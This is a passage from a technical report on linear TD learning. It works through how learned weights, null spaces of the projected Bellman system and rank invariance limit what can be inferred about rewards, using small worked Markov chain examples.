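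P_Φ retains the dynamics under only one policy. *Planning with Expectation Models* (2019) studies models that predict the average next feature vector, and credits Sutton and colleagues with showing that a linear model without actions leads TD updates to the usual fixed point. Evaluating several policies requires a model with separate predictions for each action, and the best linear model of that kind does not generally lead to the same weights as the real data. This is partly because a policy may choose different actions in different states, and mixing the linear predictions according to those choices need not give a linear prediction. Parr and colleagues keep the equivalence for action values by treating each state-action pair as a state and fixing the policy, but the resulting model still describes only that policy.

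### Undetectable reward changes

Since the reward affects w only through b = ΦᵀDr, a change Δr in the reward vector is undetectable if

ΦᵀDΔr = 0

This gives one equation per feature, which requires the changes to sum to zero across the states after each change is multiplied by the state's share of the updates and the feature's value in that state. Δr has n entries and must satisfy k equations, so the undetectable changes form a space of dimension n − k, provided the features are linearly independent and every state gets some updates. With a thousand states and ten features, this space has 990 dimensions.

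In the two-state chain with on-policy data, the reward changes that leave the weight unchanged form a one-dimensional space. They satisfy (2/11)Δr(1) + 2 × (9/11)Δr(2) = 0, or Δr(1) = −9Δr(2). For example, the reward can rise by 0.9 in state 1 and fall by 0.1 in state 2. The learner visits state 2 more often and the feature there is twice as large, so the small decrease offsets the larger increase when the weight updates are averaged. All the rewards in this table give w = 1 and value estimates of (1, 2).

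| Reward in states 1 and 2 | True values | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.7, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.33) | 0.10 |
| (−0.8, 0.4) | (1, 2) | 0.18 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (2.5, 2.67) | 0.26 |
| (0.28, 0.28) | (2.8, 2.8) | 0.28 |
| (2.8, 0) | (7, 4.67) | 0.51 |

Even an observer who knows the correct transition matrix can't tell which row is true. State 2 is worth twice as much as state 1 in the second row, the two are worth the same in the fourth, and state 1 is worth 1.5 times as much as state 2 in the last. The table could continue in both directions, since any multiple of an undetectable change is also undetectable.

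Applied to the learned estimates, the formula for exact values, (I − γP)Φw, gives the only reward for which those estimates are exact, which is (−0.8, 0.4) for every row. The true reward r minus this inferred reward is the Bellman gap, r + γPΦw − Φw. The gap is an undetectable change, since Aw = b implies that ΦᵀD times the gap is zero. If the true reward is (0.1, 0.3), the gap is (0.9, −0.1).

The smaller model predicts this second reward, (0.1, 0.3), much better than the first, (−0.8, 0.4). Its predicted rewards of 0.147 and 0.295 are within 0.05 of the second reward, but almost 0.95 away from the first in state 1. Yet the value estimates are exact for the first reward, because the reward error cancels the feature error. For the second reward, the reward error is too small to cancel it, and the value estimates are too low by 1.5 and 0.67.

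The estimates are simpler to interpret when each feature's average next value is a linear combination of the current features, that is, when every column of PΦ is a combination of the columns of Φ. Parr and colleagues prove that the estimates are then the exact values, under the true dynamics, of the projected reward Πr. This is the nearest reward vector to r that the features can express, and (I − γP)Φw recovers it. A single constant feature always meets the condition because its value never changes. With that feature and the reward (−0.8, 0.4), TD learning estimates a value of 1.82 for both states, as if each had the average reward of 0.18, so the difference between the two rewards is lost.

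More features shrink the space of undetectable changes, and some methods use the reward to choose those features. Parr and colleagues analyse a method that adds the current Bellman gap as the next feature. In the chain with reward (0.1, 0.3), the new feature is (0.9, −0.1), which gives two independent features for two states and leaves no undetectable changes. They show that if the method starts with the reward vector as its first feature, the features span the same space as r, Pr, P²r and so on. An observer who knows that a designer built the features this way can read the reward from the first column of Φ without w.

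### How many models fit the same weights

So far the transition matrix has been known. If it isn't, the observer can choose any P and then any reward that satisfies

ΦᵀDr = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φw

Choosing P uses n(n − 1) free numbers, and each P leaves n − k dimensions of reward. For a fixed weighting D, the pairs (r, P) that fit w therefore have dimension

n(n − 1) + (n − k) = n² − k

The two-state chain has three free dimensions out of four, and the problem with a thousand states and ten features has 999,990 out of a million. With one feature per state, k equals n, so the number of free dimensions is n² − n, the same as for exact values.

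Holding D fixed while P varies makes sense for off-policy data. With on-policy data, D contains the stationary distribution of P, so an observer who knows D also knows something about the dynamics. Let d be the column vector of the diagonal entries of D. Stationarity requires dᵀP = dᵀ, and only n − 1 of these n equations are independent because the entries on each side sum to 1. They reduce the dimension from n² − k to n² − n + 1 − k, which is a fall from 3 to 2 in the two-state chain and from 999,990 to 998,991 in the larger problem. If the observer knows that the data were on-policy but doesn't know the state frequencies, D changes whenever P does. The equations for the reward then change too, and the dimension is n² − k again.

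A small drop in dimension can still narrow the possible rewards considerably. In the two-state chain with w = 1, the sum r(1) + 9r(2) is 2.8 in every row of the table of rewards. An observer who knows that the updates fall on the states in proportions 2/11 and 9/11, but knows nothing about P, can conclude only that this sum lies between 1 and 10. An observer who also knows that the data are on-policy can infer that moves from state 1 to state 2 are as frequent as moves back. If a is the chance of leaving state 1, the chance of leaving state 2 must then be 2a/9, and the sum equals 1.9 + 0.9a. It therefore lies between 1.9 and 2.8, a range one tenth as wide. The individual rewards remain unbounded, since adding any multiple of (9, −1) to them leaves the sum unchanged.

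### Two environments with the same data

Access to the training data would help an observer who has only w, because the data reveal rewards that w averages away. But the textbook pair of environments mentioned earlier, which Hutter and colleagues credit to Sutton and Barto, shows why even unlimited data may not determine whether the estimates are exact.

The first environment has two states, X and Y. The process always moves from X to Y, with reward 0. From Y, it either returns to X with reward 1 or stays in Y with reward −1, each with probability 1/2.

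The second environment has three states, X, Y and Y′, and the features of Y and Y′ are the same. From X the process moves to Y or Y′ with equal probability and reward 0. State Y always gives a reward of 1 and leads to X. State Y′ always gives −1 and leads to Y or Y′ with equal probability.

A learner that sees only features and rewards gets the same stream from both environments. X appears once, followed by a reward of 0. A run of states that look like Y comes next, each followed by a reward of −1 except the last, which is followed by a reward of 1. A run of length m has probability 1/2ᵐ in both environments, and X appears again after it.

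The learner has one weight for its estimate in X and another for states that look like Y. In the first environment, the rewards of 1 and −1 average to zero in Y. The reward vector and the values are both (0, 0), and TD learning finds the values exactly with both weights at zero.

In the second environment, the reward vector is (0, 1, −1). The true values are also (0, 1, −1) at every discount factor, because the average next value is 0 from each state. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the updates to the shared weight from Y and Y′ cancel, and TD learning again ends with both weights at zero. Changing the reward from zero in every state to (0, 1, −1) is therefore undetectable. With three states and two features, the undetectable space has one dimension and consists of the multiples of (0, 1, −1).

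When each feature marks membership of one group of states, P_Φ contains the probabilities of moving between groups, which are the transition probabilities of the smaller model. If Y and Y′ are grouped in the second environment, the probability of moving from X to the group is 1, the probability of returning from the group to X is 1/2, and the average reward in the group is 0. The first environment has the same transition probabilities and average rewards, so it is the smaller model of the second.

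With both weights at zero, the gap in the Bellman equation is the reward vector. This vector is zero everywhere in the first environment and (0, 1, −1) in the second, where the average squared gap is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. No calculation on the shared stream can return 0 for one environment and 2/3 for the other, so the learner can't determine the Bellman error.

The average squared TD error, which the learner can measure, is also 2/3 at these weights in both environments. It is the sum of the Bellman error and the variance of the TD error within each state. It is all variance in the first environment, where the outcome from Y is random, and all Bellman error in the second, where Y and Y′ each have a fixed reward. To separate the two, the learner would need to know when the process had returned to the same underlying state, which it can't tell from the features.

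A learner also cannot find the weights that minimize the Bellman error, because they differ between the two environments even though the data are the same. They are (0, 0) in the first environment and, at γ = 0.9, about (−0.33, 0.17) in the second, which lowers the error there from 0.67 to 0.52. The second environment also gives a reason to be wary of the Bellman error as a target, since minimizing it moves the estimate for X away from its true value of 0.

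The projected Bellman error doesn't have this problem. It is the average squared size of the gap after projection onto the features, or (b − Aw)ᵀ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹(b − Aw) in matrix form. All the terms are averages of features and rewards that the learner sees, so two environments with the same data have the same projected error. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how close an estimate is to the TD fixed point. The error is zero at the fixed point whether or not the estimates are exact, so it can be used to check that learning has finished but not to measure the size of the undetectable part of the reward.

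### What the weights do determine

When the dynamics are known, the weights determine k facts about the reward, which are the entries of b = ΦᵀDr. The observer can compute b as Aw. Each entry is a sum over all states of the state's reward multiplied by its share of the updates and its value of one feature. w and P identify a weighted sum of rewards cᵀr exactly when c is a linear combination of the columns of DΦ. For any other c, some change to the reward alters the sum but leaves w the same.

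In the two-state chain, DΦ is proportional to (1, 9), so the observer knows that r(1) + 9r(2) = 2.8. This equation does not determine the reward in either state, the difference between the two rewards, or even the average reward.

The identified sums are easier to interpret when the features mark groups of states. The observer then learns the average reward in each group, and if a group contains only one state, that average is the state's reward. In the three-state environment, an observer who knows P can conclude that the reward in X is 0 and that the rewards in Y and Y′ average 0, but cannot determine how much those two rewards differ.

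When the dynamics are unknown, most of these facts disappear, because A depends on P. One survives if the data are on-policy and the features include a constant, or can be combined to make one. The weight on a constant feature stops moving, on average, only when the TD error averages zero over all the updates. This means that

dᵀr + γdᵀPΦw − dᵀΦw = 0

With on-policy data dᵀP = dᵀ, so the transition matrix drops out:

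dᵀr = (1 − γ)dᵀΦw

The average reward per step therefore equals (1 − γ) times the average estimated value, whatever P is. This holds even when the estimates are inaccurate.

The values V = (10, 5) at γ = 0.9 provide a check. With one feature per state, giving both features the same weight produces a constant function. The previous section gave two possible reward vectors for these values, (1, 0.5) with self-loops and (5.5, −4) with alternation. If the process spends half its time in each state, as it must under alternation and as it does under self-loops if half the runs start in each, both reward vectors average 0.75. This equals the average value, 7.5, multiplied by 1 − γ = 0.1.

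Suppose the estimates differ between states and the observer knows only that P has the stationary distribution d. Then the average reward and its multiples are the only weighted sums of rewards that the weights determine. For any other combination of the columns of DΦ, some permitted change in P alters the result. The observer can therefore learn from the weights how much reward the policy earns per step without learning which states supply it.

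The observer needs the state frequencies d to compute the average reward exactly. Without them, the observer can only bound it, because the average estimate lies between the lowest and highest estimates. The average reward therefore lies between (1 − γ) times the lowest estimate and (1 − γ) times the highest. For V = (10, 5) and γ = 0.9, it lies between 0.5 and 1. With off-policy data, the current and next states have different distributions, so the average reward is the average estimate over the current states minus γ times the average estimate over the next states.

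Recovering the average reward from the value estimates requires the constant feature. The two-state chain's only feature isn't constant, and with a reward of 1 in both states, the on-policy estimates were (3.57, 7.14). Their average under the stationary distribution is 6.49, which would imply an average reward of 0.65 instead of 1.

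## What does the null space of the projected Bellman system show?

The previous section recovered facts about the reward from a given weight vector w. But the system Aw = b can have many solutions, and a trained agent ends up with only one of them. Any two solutions differ by a vector in the null space of A, the set of all v with Av = 0, and adding any such v to a solution gives another solution. When the null space contains only the zero vector, the system has exactly one solution.

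Linear algebra alone doesn't settle whether the extra solutions matter for the reward, because they might not correspond to any environment. Hutter and colleagues proved that if the features can express the true values, every solution gives the exact values of some environment with the same A and b.

### The Bellman template

Hutter and colleagues consider triples (w, R, T) of a weight vector, a reward function and a transition function (w, r and P in this report). They write the projected Bellman system as (A − γB)w = b. For ordinary TD learning, their A is ΦᵀDΦ and their B is ΦᵀDPΦ, so their A − γB is ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ. Below, as in the earlier sections, A denotes this whole matrix.

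The Bellman template takes ΦᵀDΦ, ΦᵀDPΦ and ΦᵀDr as fixed and sets these conditions on a triple:

- The estimates are exact, so Φw = r + γPΦw.
- The reward and the dynamics reproduce the three fixed averages.
- The weights solve Aw = b.

The last condition follows from the others, because multiplying the first equation by ΦᵀD turns it into Aw = b. A triple that meets the conditions consists of an environment and weights that represent its value function exactly. The average TD update depends only on A and b, so it is the same function of the weights in every such environment. Hutter and colleagues say that ambiguity holds if the template has solutions with different weight vectors.

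This definition doesn't count environments that differ in reward and dynamics but share the same weights. Suppose the updates in the two-state chain fall on the states in proportions 2/11 and 9/11, so that w = 1. Now replace the dynamics with a chain that never leaves state 1 and leaves state 2 with probability 1/9, and replace the reward (−0.8, 0.4) with (0.1, 0.3). The values are still (1, 2), the three averages are the same as before, and the weight is still 1. Both the reward and the dynamics have changed, but the definition finds no ambiguity. (The new chain has a different stationary distribution, so this example requires off-policy data.)

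The framework also covers TD(λ), with a blended matrix in place of P, and many projections besides the one in TD learning. Hutter and colleagues always average over the stationary distribution, but they allow a second set of functions to replace the features on the left of each average. This covers off-policy data if each of these functions is a feature multiplied by the ratio of the state's off-policy frequency to its stationary frequency.

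### The lemma and its proof

Ambiguity holds exactly when A has a non-trivial null space (Hutter and colleagues, Lemma A.1). This result relies on their assumption that the features can express the values of a true environment, which guarantees that the template has at least one solution.

Suppose first that ambiguity holds, so that two triples (w, r, P) and (w′, r′, P′) solve the template with w ≠ w′. They share the three averages, so they share A and b. Subtracting Aw′ = b from Aw = b gives A(w − w′) = 0, so w − w′ is a nonzero vector in the null space of A.

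For the converse, take a solution (w, r, P) and a nonzero v with Av = 0. Choose any number ξ other than zero and define a new triple with the same transition matrix P and

w_ξ = w + ξv

r_ξ = r + ξ(I − γP)Φv

The new weights represent the new values exactly, because (I − γP)Φw_ξ = r_ξ. The averages ΦᵀDΦ and ΦᵀDPΦ stay the same, since they don't contain the reward. The remaining average is

ΦᵀDr_ξ = ΦᵀDr + ξΦᵀD(I − γP)Φv = b + ξAv = b

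The new triple solves the same template with different weights, so ambiguity holds. The published proof assumes ξ is positive, but no step depends on its sign.

All the alternatives in this proof have the true dynamics and differ from the true environment only in the reward, by ξ(I − γP)Φv, so an observer who learns P exactly still can't rule out any of them. If the observer knew the exact values as well as P, only one reward would fit.

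### A chain in which every weight is a fixed point

The two-state chain has a non-trivial null space when the learner updates both states equally often, for example by sweeping through them in turn. The vector (I − γP)Φ is (−0.8, 0.4), as before, so

A = 1 × 1/2 × (−0.8) + 2 × 1/2 × 0.4 = 0

In the notation of Hutter and colleagues, A − γB is 2.5 − 0.9 × 25/9, which is also zero. The smaller model from the previous section shows the same cancellation, since its predicted next feature is now 10/9 of the current one and discounting by 0.9 exactly offsets this growth.

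With A = 0 and a single weight, every number is in the null space. Applying the lemma to a reward of zero with v = 1 gives the rewards ξ(−0.8, 0.4), which have values ξ(1, 2). All of these rewards give b = r(1)/2 + r(2) = 0. The table shows four of them and one reward outside the family.

| Reward in states 1 and 2 | True values | b |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.4) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| (−8, 4) | (10, 20) | 0 |
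| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.4) | (−1, −2) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (7.5, 8.33) | 1 |

The projected Bellman system is 0 × w = 0 in each of the first four rows, even though state 2 is the better state in the first two and the worse one in the fourth. The average update, b − Aw, is therefore zero at every weight. So if the designer sets the initial weight to 3, a learner that makes average updates stays at 3 and estimates the values as (3, 6), whichever of the four rewards it receives.

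The weight does change when a learner updates from individual transitions. With the reward (−0.8, 0.4) and w = 3, an update in state 1 raises the weight by 1.6α, and an update in state 2 lowers it by 1.6α on average. If the learner draws its transitions independently, the expected weight after any number of updates is still the starting weight, whatever ξ is, but how much the weight varies depends on the reward. A weight that starts at zero stays there if the reward is zero and varies otherwise.

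These environments have the same A and b but different raw data. Anyone with a log of the rewards could tell (−0.8, 0.4) from (0.8, −0.4) after a single transition. But no one could tell apart the two textbook environments in the previous section, even with an endless log of features and rewards. The lemma's ambiguity concerns only what remains after TD learning averages the data.

Another learning method can have a trivial null space on the same data. Because the feature distinguishes the two states, a learner could minimize the Bellman error by choosing the w that brings w(−0.8, 0.4) closest to the reward vector. For the reward ξ(−0.8, 0.4), that learner finds w = ξ, which reveals the reward's size and sign. However, it does badly on the last row of the table, where it finds w = 0.5 and estimates values of (0.5, 1) instead of (7.5, 8.33).

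### When no weight solves the system

With the reward (0, 1), the system becomes 0 × w = 1 and has no solution. Each TD update raises the weight by α on average, so the weight grows without limit. Under fitted Q-iteration, it also drifts, by 0.4 per iteration. Gradient-TD methods are designed to remain stable on off-policy data by reducing the projected Bellman error. Here that error is 0.4 at every weight, so on average these methods leave the weight where it started. Hutter and colleagues point out that the convergence proof for GTD2, one of these methods, excludes such cases by assuming that A is invertible.

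The lemma doesn't apply to this reward because the template has no solution. The values (7.5, 8.33) aren't a multiple of (1, 2), so the features can't express them, and the construction has no environment to start from. Since weights that give the true values solve Aw = b under any weighting, a missing fixed point is a sign that the features can't express those values.

An observer who knows P and the weighting, and sees that the weight does not tend to drift and so is at a fixed point, can conclude that b is zero and therefore that r(1) = −2r(2). This follows from the absence of drift and would hold whether the weight was 3 or −50.

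*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that the projected Bellman equation for Q-learning may also have no solution or several. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming the best action is taken in the next state. Choosing the best action makes the equation nonlinear, so the null space of a single matrix no longer describes all the solutions.

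The TD solution can also have a large error when A is only nearly singular. Kolter, in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, constructs a two-state chain in which each state is equally likely to come next. At γ = 0.99 the values are (1, 1.05), and the single feature can represent them almost exactly. A passes through zero when about 71 per cent of the updates fall on state 1, and the error in the TD solution grows without bound near that point. If the feature could represent the values exactly, the TD solution would be correct for every distribution of updates except the one that makes A zero. Kolter proposes reweighting the data to stay within a set of distributions for which he can bound the error.

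The running example behaves the same way if the reward changes from (−0.8, 0.4) to (−0.8, 0.41). The true values become about (1.08, 2.08). The solution of Aw = b is about 7.3 with 49.9 per cent of the updates on state 1, and about −5.2 with 50.1 per cent. An observer who took these estimates to be exact would infer a reward about seven times too large from the first and a reward with the wrong signs from the second. With 50.1 per cent, A is negative, so TD learning would diverge, but a least-squares method would still return −5.2.

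### Undetectable rewards that the null space misses

The null space accounts for only some of the undetectable reward changes from the previous section. Such a change Δr alters the true values by (I − γP)⁻¹Δr. Suppose the features can express this change in values as Φv. Then Δr = (I − γP)Φv, and

Av = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φv = ΦᵀDΔr = 0

so v is in the null space. Conversely, the proof of the lemma showed that every v in the null space produces an undetectable change of this form. The null space therefore captures exactly the undetectable changes that alter the values in a way the features can express.

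In the two-state chain with equal weighting, that covers all of them, but it no longer does if we add a third state. Suppose state 3 always leads back to itself and has a feature value of 0, and each state receives a third of the updates. A is still zero, and the null space still gives multiples of the reward change (−0.8, 0.4, 0). But the reward in state 3 can now be anything, because updates there never move the weight. Raising it by 1 raises the true value of state 3 by 10, while the estimate stays at 0. The features can't express this change, so it doesn't appear in the null space.

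The null space can therefore be trivial even when many rewards are undetectable. The table compares two weightings of the two-state chain for an observer who knows P, where c is any number.

| | Updates in proportions 2/11 and 9/11 | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6/11 | 0 |
| Solutions for the reward (−0.8, 0.4) | w = 1 | every w |
| Rewards that fit a final weight of 1 | (−0.8, 0.4) + c(9, −1) | c(−0.8, 0.4) |
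| Those whose values the feature can express | only (−0.8, 0.4) | all of them |

With either weighting, the rewards that fit the learned weight w lie on a line. Under the unequal weighting, w determines which line it is, since r(1) + 9r(2) must equal 2.8w. The null space is trivial here, which fixes w but not r. An observer could identify the reward by assuming that the feature expresses the true values, as Hutter and colleagues do, but the observer can't use w to test that assumption because every other reward on the line gives the same w. Under equal weighting, every w leads to the same line, and the assumption would not narrow the possibilities at all.

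The textbook pair that Hutter and colleagues use to motivate their framework doesn't meet their definition of ambiguity, because no weights can express the true values of the three-state environment. For that environment at γ = 0.9, A is one third of the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1.1). That matrix has determinant 1.1 − 0.81 = 0.29, so A has a trivial null space and TD learning has a single fixed point. The previous section showed that the reward is still undetermined, so checking only whether A is invertible would miss the problem.

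### Redundant features

Some vectors in the null space have no effect on the reward. Features are redundant if they are linearly dependent, meaning that Φv = 0 for some nonzero v, so Av = 0 too. Adding ξv to the weights doesn't change the value estimates, and the corresponding reward change, ξ(I − γP)Φv, is zero. The definition of ambiguity still includes this case because it requires only that the weight vectors differ.

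Suppose a designer includes the feature of the two-state chain twice, so the rows of Φ are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (101, −100) all give the estimates (1, 2). Every TD update changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. With on-policy data and the reward (−0.8, 0.4), their sum converges to 1. A learner that starts at (0, 0) finishes at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (3, 0) finishes at (2, −1). Both learners end with the same estimate for every state, so the −1 is not evidence that the agent learned to avoid the second feature.

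This example is ambiguous under Lemma A.1 but not under Corollary A.2, which Hutter and colleagues describe as effectively a restatement of the lemma. The corollary requires the function Φv, rather than the vector v, to be nonzero, which excludes cases caused only by redundant features. Its condition is more useful for questions about the reward, because only a v with Av = 0 and Φv ≠ 0 yields a different reward. Such a v exists exactly when A has a lower rank than Φ, which is when the condition Wu and colleagues call rank invariance fails.

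Redundant features are common in practice. Wang and Zhang observe that several well-known successes of linear methods used linearly dependent features. They add that a designer who takes features from a neural network usually can't guarantee independence, and that an agent that receives its observations one at a time can't check for it. They prove that with on-policy data, fixed points always exist despite the redundancy, and all of them give the same values, except perhaps in states that the process has zero probability of visiting.

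When there are more features than states, the features must be linearly dependent. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the fixed-point equation then has infinitely many solutions for the weights, while the learned values are unique and equal to the true ones. This requires that the features can express every function of the states. If every state also receives some updates, ΦᵀDΔr = 0 only when Δr = 0, so every reward change is detectable. An observer who knows P can then recover the whole reward vector from Φw.

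### Which solution the learner finds

When there are several fixed points, the starting weights often decide where TD learning ends up. Wu and colleagues prove that if average TD updates converge from every starting point w₀, the limit is

Aᴰb + (I − AAᴰ)w₀

where Aᴰ is the Drazin inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when A is singular. The first term depends only on A and b. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in the null space, which the updates never change. For the duplicated feature and a start at (3, 0), the two terms are (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and they add up to (2, −1). In the chain with A = 0 and b = 0, the first term vanishes and the limit is w₀.

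Other methods can reach different solutions on the same data. When several weight vectors fit equally well, fitted Q-iteration selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. With the duplicated feature, it reaches (0.5, 0.5) from any start. In the chain with A = 0 and b = 0, however, it stays at its starting weight, as TD learning does. A program that solves Aw = b directly and returns the smallest solution gives w = 0 in that chain, so the estimates are zero in both states whether the true values are (10, 20) or (−1, −2).

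Regularization imposes a similar preference for small weights during learning. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024) notes that researchers often add it to ensure that an off-policy fixed point exists. The usual form penalizes the squared size of the weights, with a number η setting the strength of the penalty. Manek and Kolter, in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, give the resulting solution as

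w = (A + ηI)⁻¹b

In the chain with A = 0, the penalized solution is w = b/η. When b is zero, the weight is zero for any positive η. With the reward (0, 1), which has no ordinary fixed point, the weight is 10 at η = 0.1 and 100 at η = 0.01. The penalty produces a solution, but the scale of the estimates depends on the designer's choice of η.

A penalty can also make a nonsingular system singular. If three-quarters of the updates fall on state 1, then A = −0.4. The reward (−0.8, 0.4) gives b = −0.4, so the unregularized solution is w = 1, although TD learning would diverge from it. With the penalty, w = −0.4/(η − 0.4), which is 2 at η = 0.2, undefined at η = 0.4 and −1 at η = 0.8. Penalties above 0.4 make TD learning converge, but to a negative weight, so the estimates have the wrong sign.

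Manek and Kolter found the same effects in a three-state chain with two features that can nearly express the true values. With 5 per cent of the updates on each of the first two states and 90 per cent on the third, the regularized system is singular when η is about 0.063. They also found a weighting for which no penalty makes the estimates more accurate than guessing zero everywhere. An observer who sees small, stable weights therefore can't assume that the estimates are close to the true values.

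Noise in the updates can also influence which fixed point TD learning reaches. *DR3* (2021) studies networks with enough parameters to fit every transition in the training data, so that many parameter settings have zero TD error. It proves that noisy TD updates act as an implicit regularizer. A fixed point is stable in the directions that the TD equations leave free if it is a stationary point of this regularizer and meets a stability condition on the updates.

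The average TD update, the smallest-solution rule and explicit regularization all compute the final weights from A, b and the designer's settings, such as w₀ or η. The lemma's environments share A and b, so for given settings each method returns the same weights in all of them. Observing those weights therefore leaves the relative odds of the rewards in the family unchanged. A sampled learner is a partial exception, because how far its weights wander depends on the reward.

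A starting weight can be evidence about the reward if it comes from earlier training. Suppose an agent first learns on-policy with the reward (−0.8, 0.4) and reaches w = 1, then continues with equal updates to both states. The average update is now zero, so the weight stays at 1 and reflects the reward only because of the earlier training. An observer who has only the final weight can't distinguish this agent from one whose designer set the weight to 1.

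## When do the data leave the weights themselves undetermined?

The two-state chain has one fixed point when the updates follow its stationary distribution, and either infinitely many or none when they weight both states equally. The reward does not affect whether there is exactly one fixed point, because A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ contains only the features, the state weighting, the dynamics and the discount factor. We can therefore check whether the data determine the weights without observing any rewards.

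### On-policy data

On-policy data with linearly independent features always determine the weights. The argument comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, and it takes only a few lines when the number of states is finite. Pick any weight vector v and write f = Φv for the estimates it produces. Then

vᵀAv = fᵀDf − γfᵀDPf

The first term is the squared length of f, with each state weighted by its share d(s) of the updates: ‖f‖² = Σ d(s)f(s)². The second term involves Pf, the average of f over the next states. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so ‖Pf‖² is at most the average of f² over the next states. With on-policy data, the next states have the same distribution as the current ones, which makes that average equal to ‖f‖². Hence ‖Pf‖ ≤ ‖f‖. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives fᵀDPf ≤ ‖f‖ × ‖Pf‖ ≤ ‖f‖², and therefore

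vᵀAv ≥ (1 − γ)‖Φv‖²

If the features are linearly independent and every state gets some updates, the right side is positive for every nonzero v. A matrix with this property is called positive definite. A has an inverse, since Av = 0 for a nonzero v would make vᵀAv zero.

The two-state chain shows why the proof needs the stationary distribution. Its feature is f = (1, 2), and the average next feature is Pf = (2, 1.78). Under the stationary weighting, the squared length falls from 3.45 for f to 3.31 for Pf. Under equal weighting, it rises from 2.5 to 3.58, because the updates give state 1, where the feature doubles on the next step, much more weight than it has in the long run.

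The bound weakens as γ approaches 1, and for some features it is exact. A single constant feature has A = 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 an error of 0.01 in b moves the weight by 1. On the same chain, the weight for the feature (1, 2) is less sensitive to such errors because its on-policy A is (38 − 36γ)/11, which stays above 2/11 for every γ below 1.

The inequality also applies when features are redundant. If Av = 0, it implies Φv = 0, so adding v to the weights changes no estimate. Likewise, Aᵀv = 0 implies Φv = 0, because vᵀAᵀv = vᵀAv. Every such v then satisfies vᵀb = (Φv)ᵀDr = 0, so b is orthogonal to the null space of Aᵀ and a solution exists. On-policy data therefore determine every estimate, even if they leave some weights undetermined.

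Wang and Zhang prove the corresponding results for infinite state spaces. They also prove a harder result, that the weights learned from sampled TD updates approach a bounded set of fixed points. Earlier proofs showed that the updates approach a single point, so they don't apply when there are many fixed points. Wang and Zhang's proof requires no change to the algorithm and no special assumption about how the features depend on each other.

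### Features that are safe under any weighting

Some features need no help from the data. Suppose the designer divides the states into blocks and gives each block its own feature, equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside. This is called state aggregation. Let m(i) be the share of updates that fall in block i, and let Q(i, j) be the average probability of moving from block i to block j, with the states of block i weighted by their updates. Then

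A = M(I − γQ)

where M is the diagonal matrix of the shares m(i). Each row of Q sums to 1. If Av = 0, then v = γQv, so every entry of v equals γ times an average of the entries of v. That is impossible for the entry with the largest absolute value unless it is zero. A is therefore non-singular as long as every block gets some updates, whatever the dynamics and the weighting. In each row of A, the diagonal entry also exceeds the absolute values of the other entries combined, which guarantees that average TD updates converge for a small enough step size.

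A unique answer can still be a poor one. If both states of the two-state chain go into one block and the reward is (−0.8, 0.4), on-policy data give an estimate of 1.82 for both states. Equal updates give −2, because the average reward over the updates is then −0.2. Both answers are unique, and they disagree about the sign. (Aggregation also hides how the rewards differ within a block.)

The argument about the largest entry also works for a wider class of features. Hutter and colleagues describe a method, due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which the designer picks a few representative states and makes the features of every other state a weighted average of theirs. Every estimate is then a weighted average of the estimates at the representative states, so the largest and smallest estimates always occur there. If the method also computes its updates only at those states, the same proof applies,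 but the method ignores the rewards at all other states.

Something similar can happen in the two-state chain, because the estimate in state 1 is always half the estimate in state 2. A learner that updates only in state 2 has A = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and with the reward (−0.8, 0.4) it finds w = 1. It would still find w = 1 if the reward in state 1 were −100.

### The exact condition

These safe cases are sufficient but not necessary. Wu and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition, which is that A is non-singular exactly when the features are linearly independent and A has the same rank as Φ, a property called rank invariance. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns. A's rank can't exceed Φ's, and Φ's can't exceed the number of features k. A is non-singular when its rank is k, which requires all three numbers to be equal.

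Wu and colleagues conclude that the system Aw = b has a solution for every reward exactly when rank invariance holds. As the reward vector r varies, b = ΦᵀDr takes every value in a space whose dimension is the rank of Φ. The possible values of Aw form a subspace of that space, whose dimension is the rank of A. Without rank invariance, this subspace is smaller, so the system has solutions for only some rewards. All four combinations occur in the two-state chain at γ = 0.9, with either one copy of its feature or two.

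| Features and updates | Independent features | Rank invariance | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, on-policy | yes | yes | exactly one for every reward |
| Two copies, on-policy | no | yes | infinitely many, all with the same estimates |
| One copy, equal updates | yes | no | every weight if b = 0, none otherwise |
| Two copies, equal updates | no | no | every weight vector if b = 0, none otherwise |

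Rank invariance matters more than independence for questions about value estimates. Wu and colleagues prove that when the features can express the true values, every solution gives those values if and only if rank invariance holds.

The third row is a counterexample to a published claim. Ghosh and Bellemare stated that with linearly independent features and off-policy data, a TD fixed point is unique whenever one exists. They cited a paper by Lagoudakis and Parr, but Wu and colleagues report that this paper contains no such result and that the claim is false in general. The third row has a single nonzero feature, which is trivially linearly independent, yet every weight is a fixed point when the reward is (−0.8, 0.4).

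Wu and colleagues also correct a second claim in the same paper, that TD with independent features converges only if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, when A = 0 and b = 0, the average update is zero, so the learner converges by staying at its starting weight.

Wu and colleagues prove that rank invariance also holds under any weighting if each feature's average next value is a linear combination of the current features. Any set of features that can express every function of the states meets this condition. But TD learning can still fail to reach a solution that is unique and exact. If we add a second feature that is 0 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2 to the two-state chain with equal updates and γ = 0.95, the two features can express any values and A is invertible. However, both eigenvalues of A are negative, so average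 TD updates move away from the solution, although a program that solves Aw = b directly would find it.

### How the discount factor changes the answer

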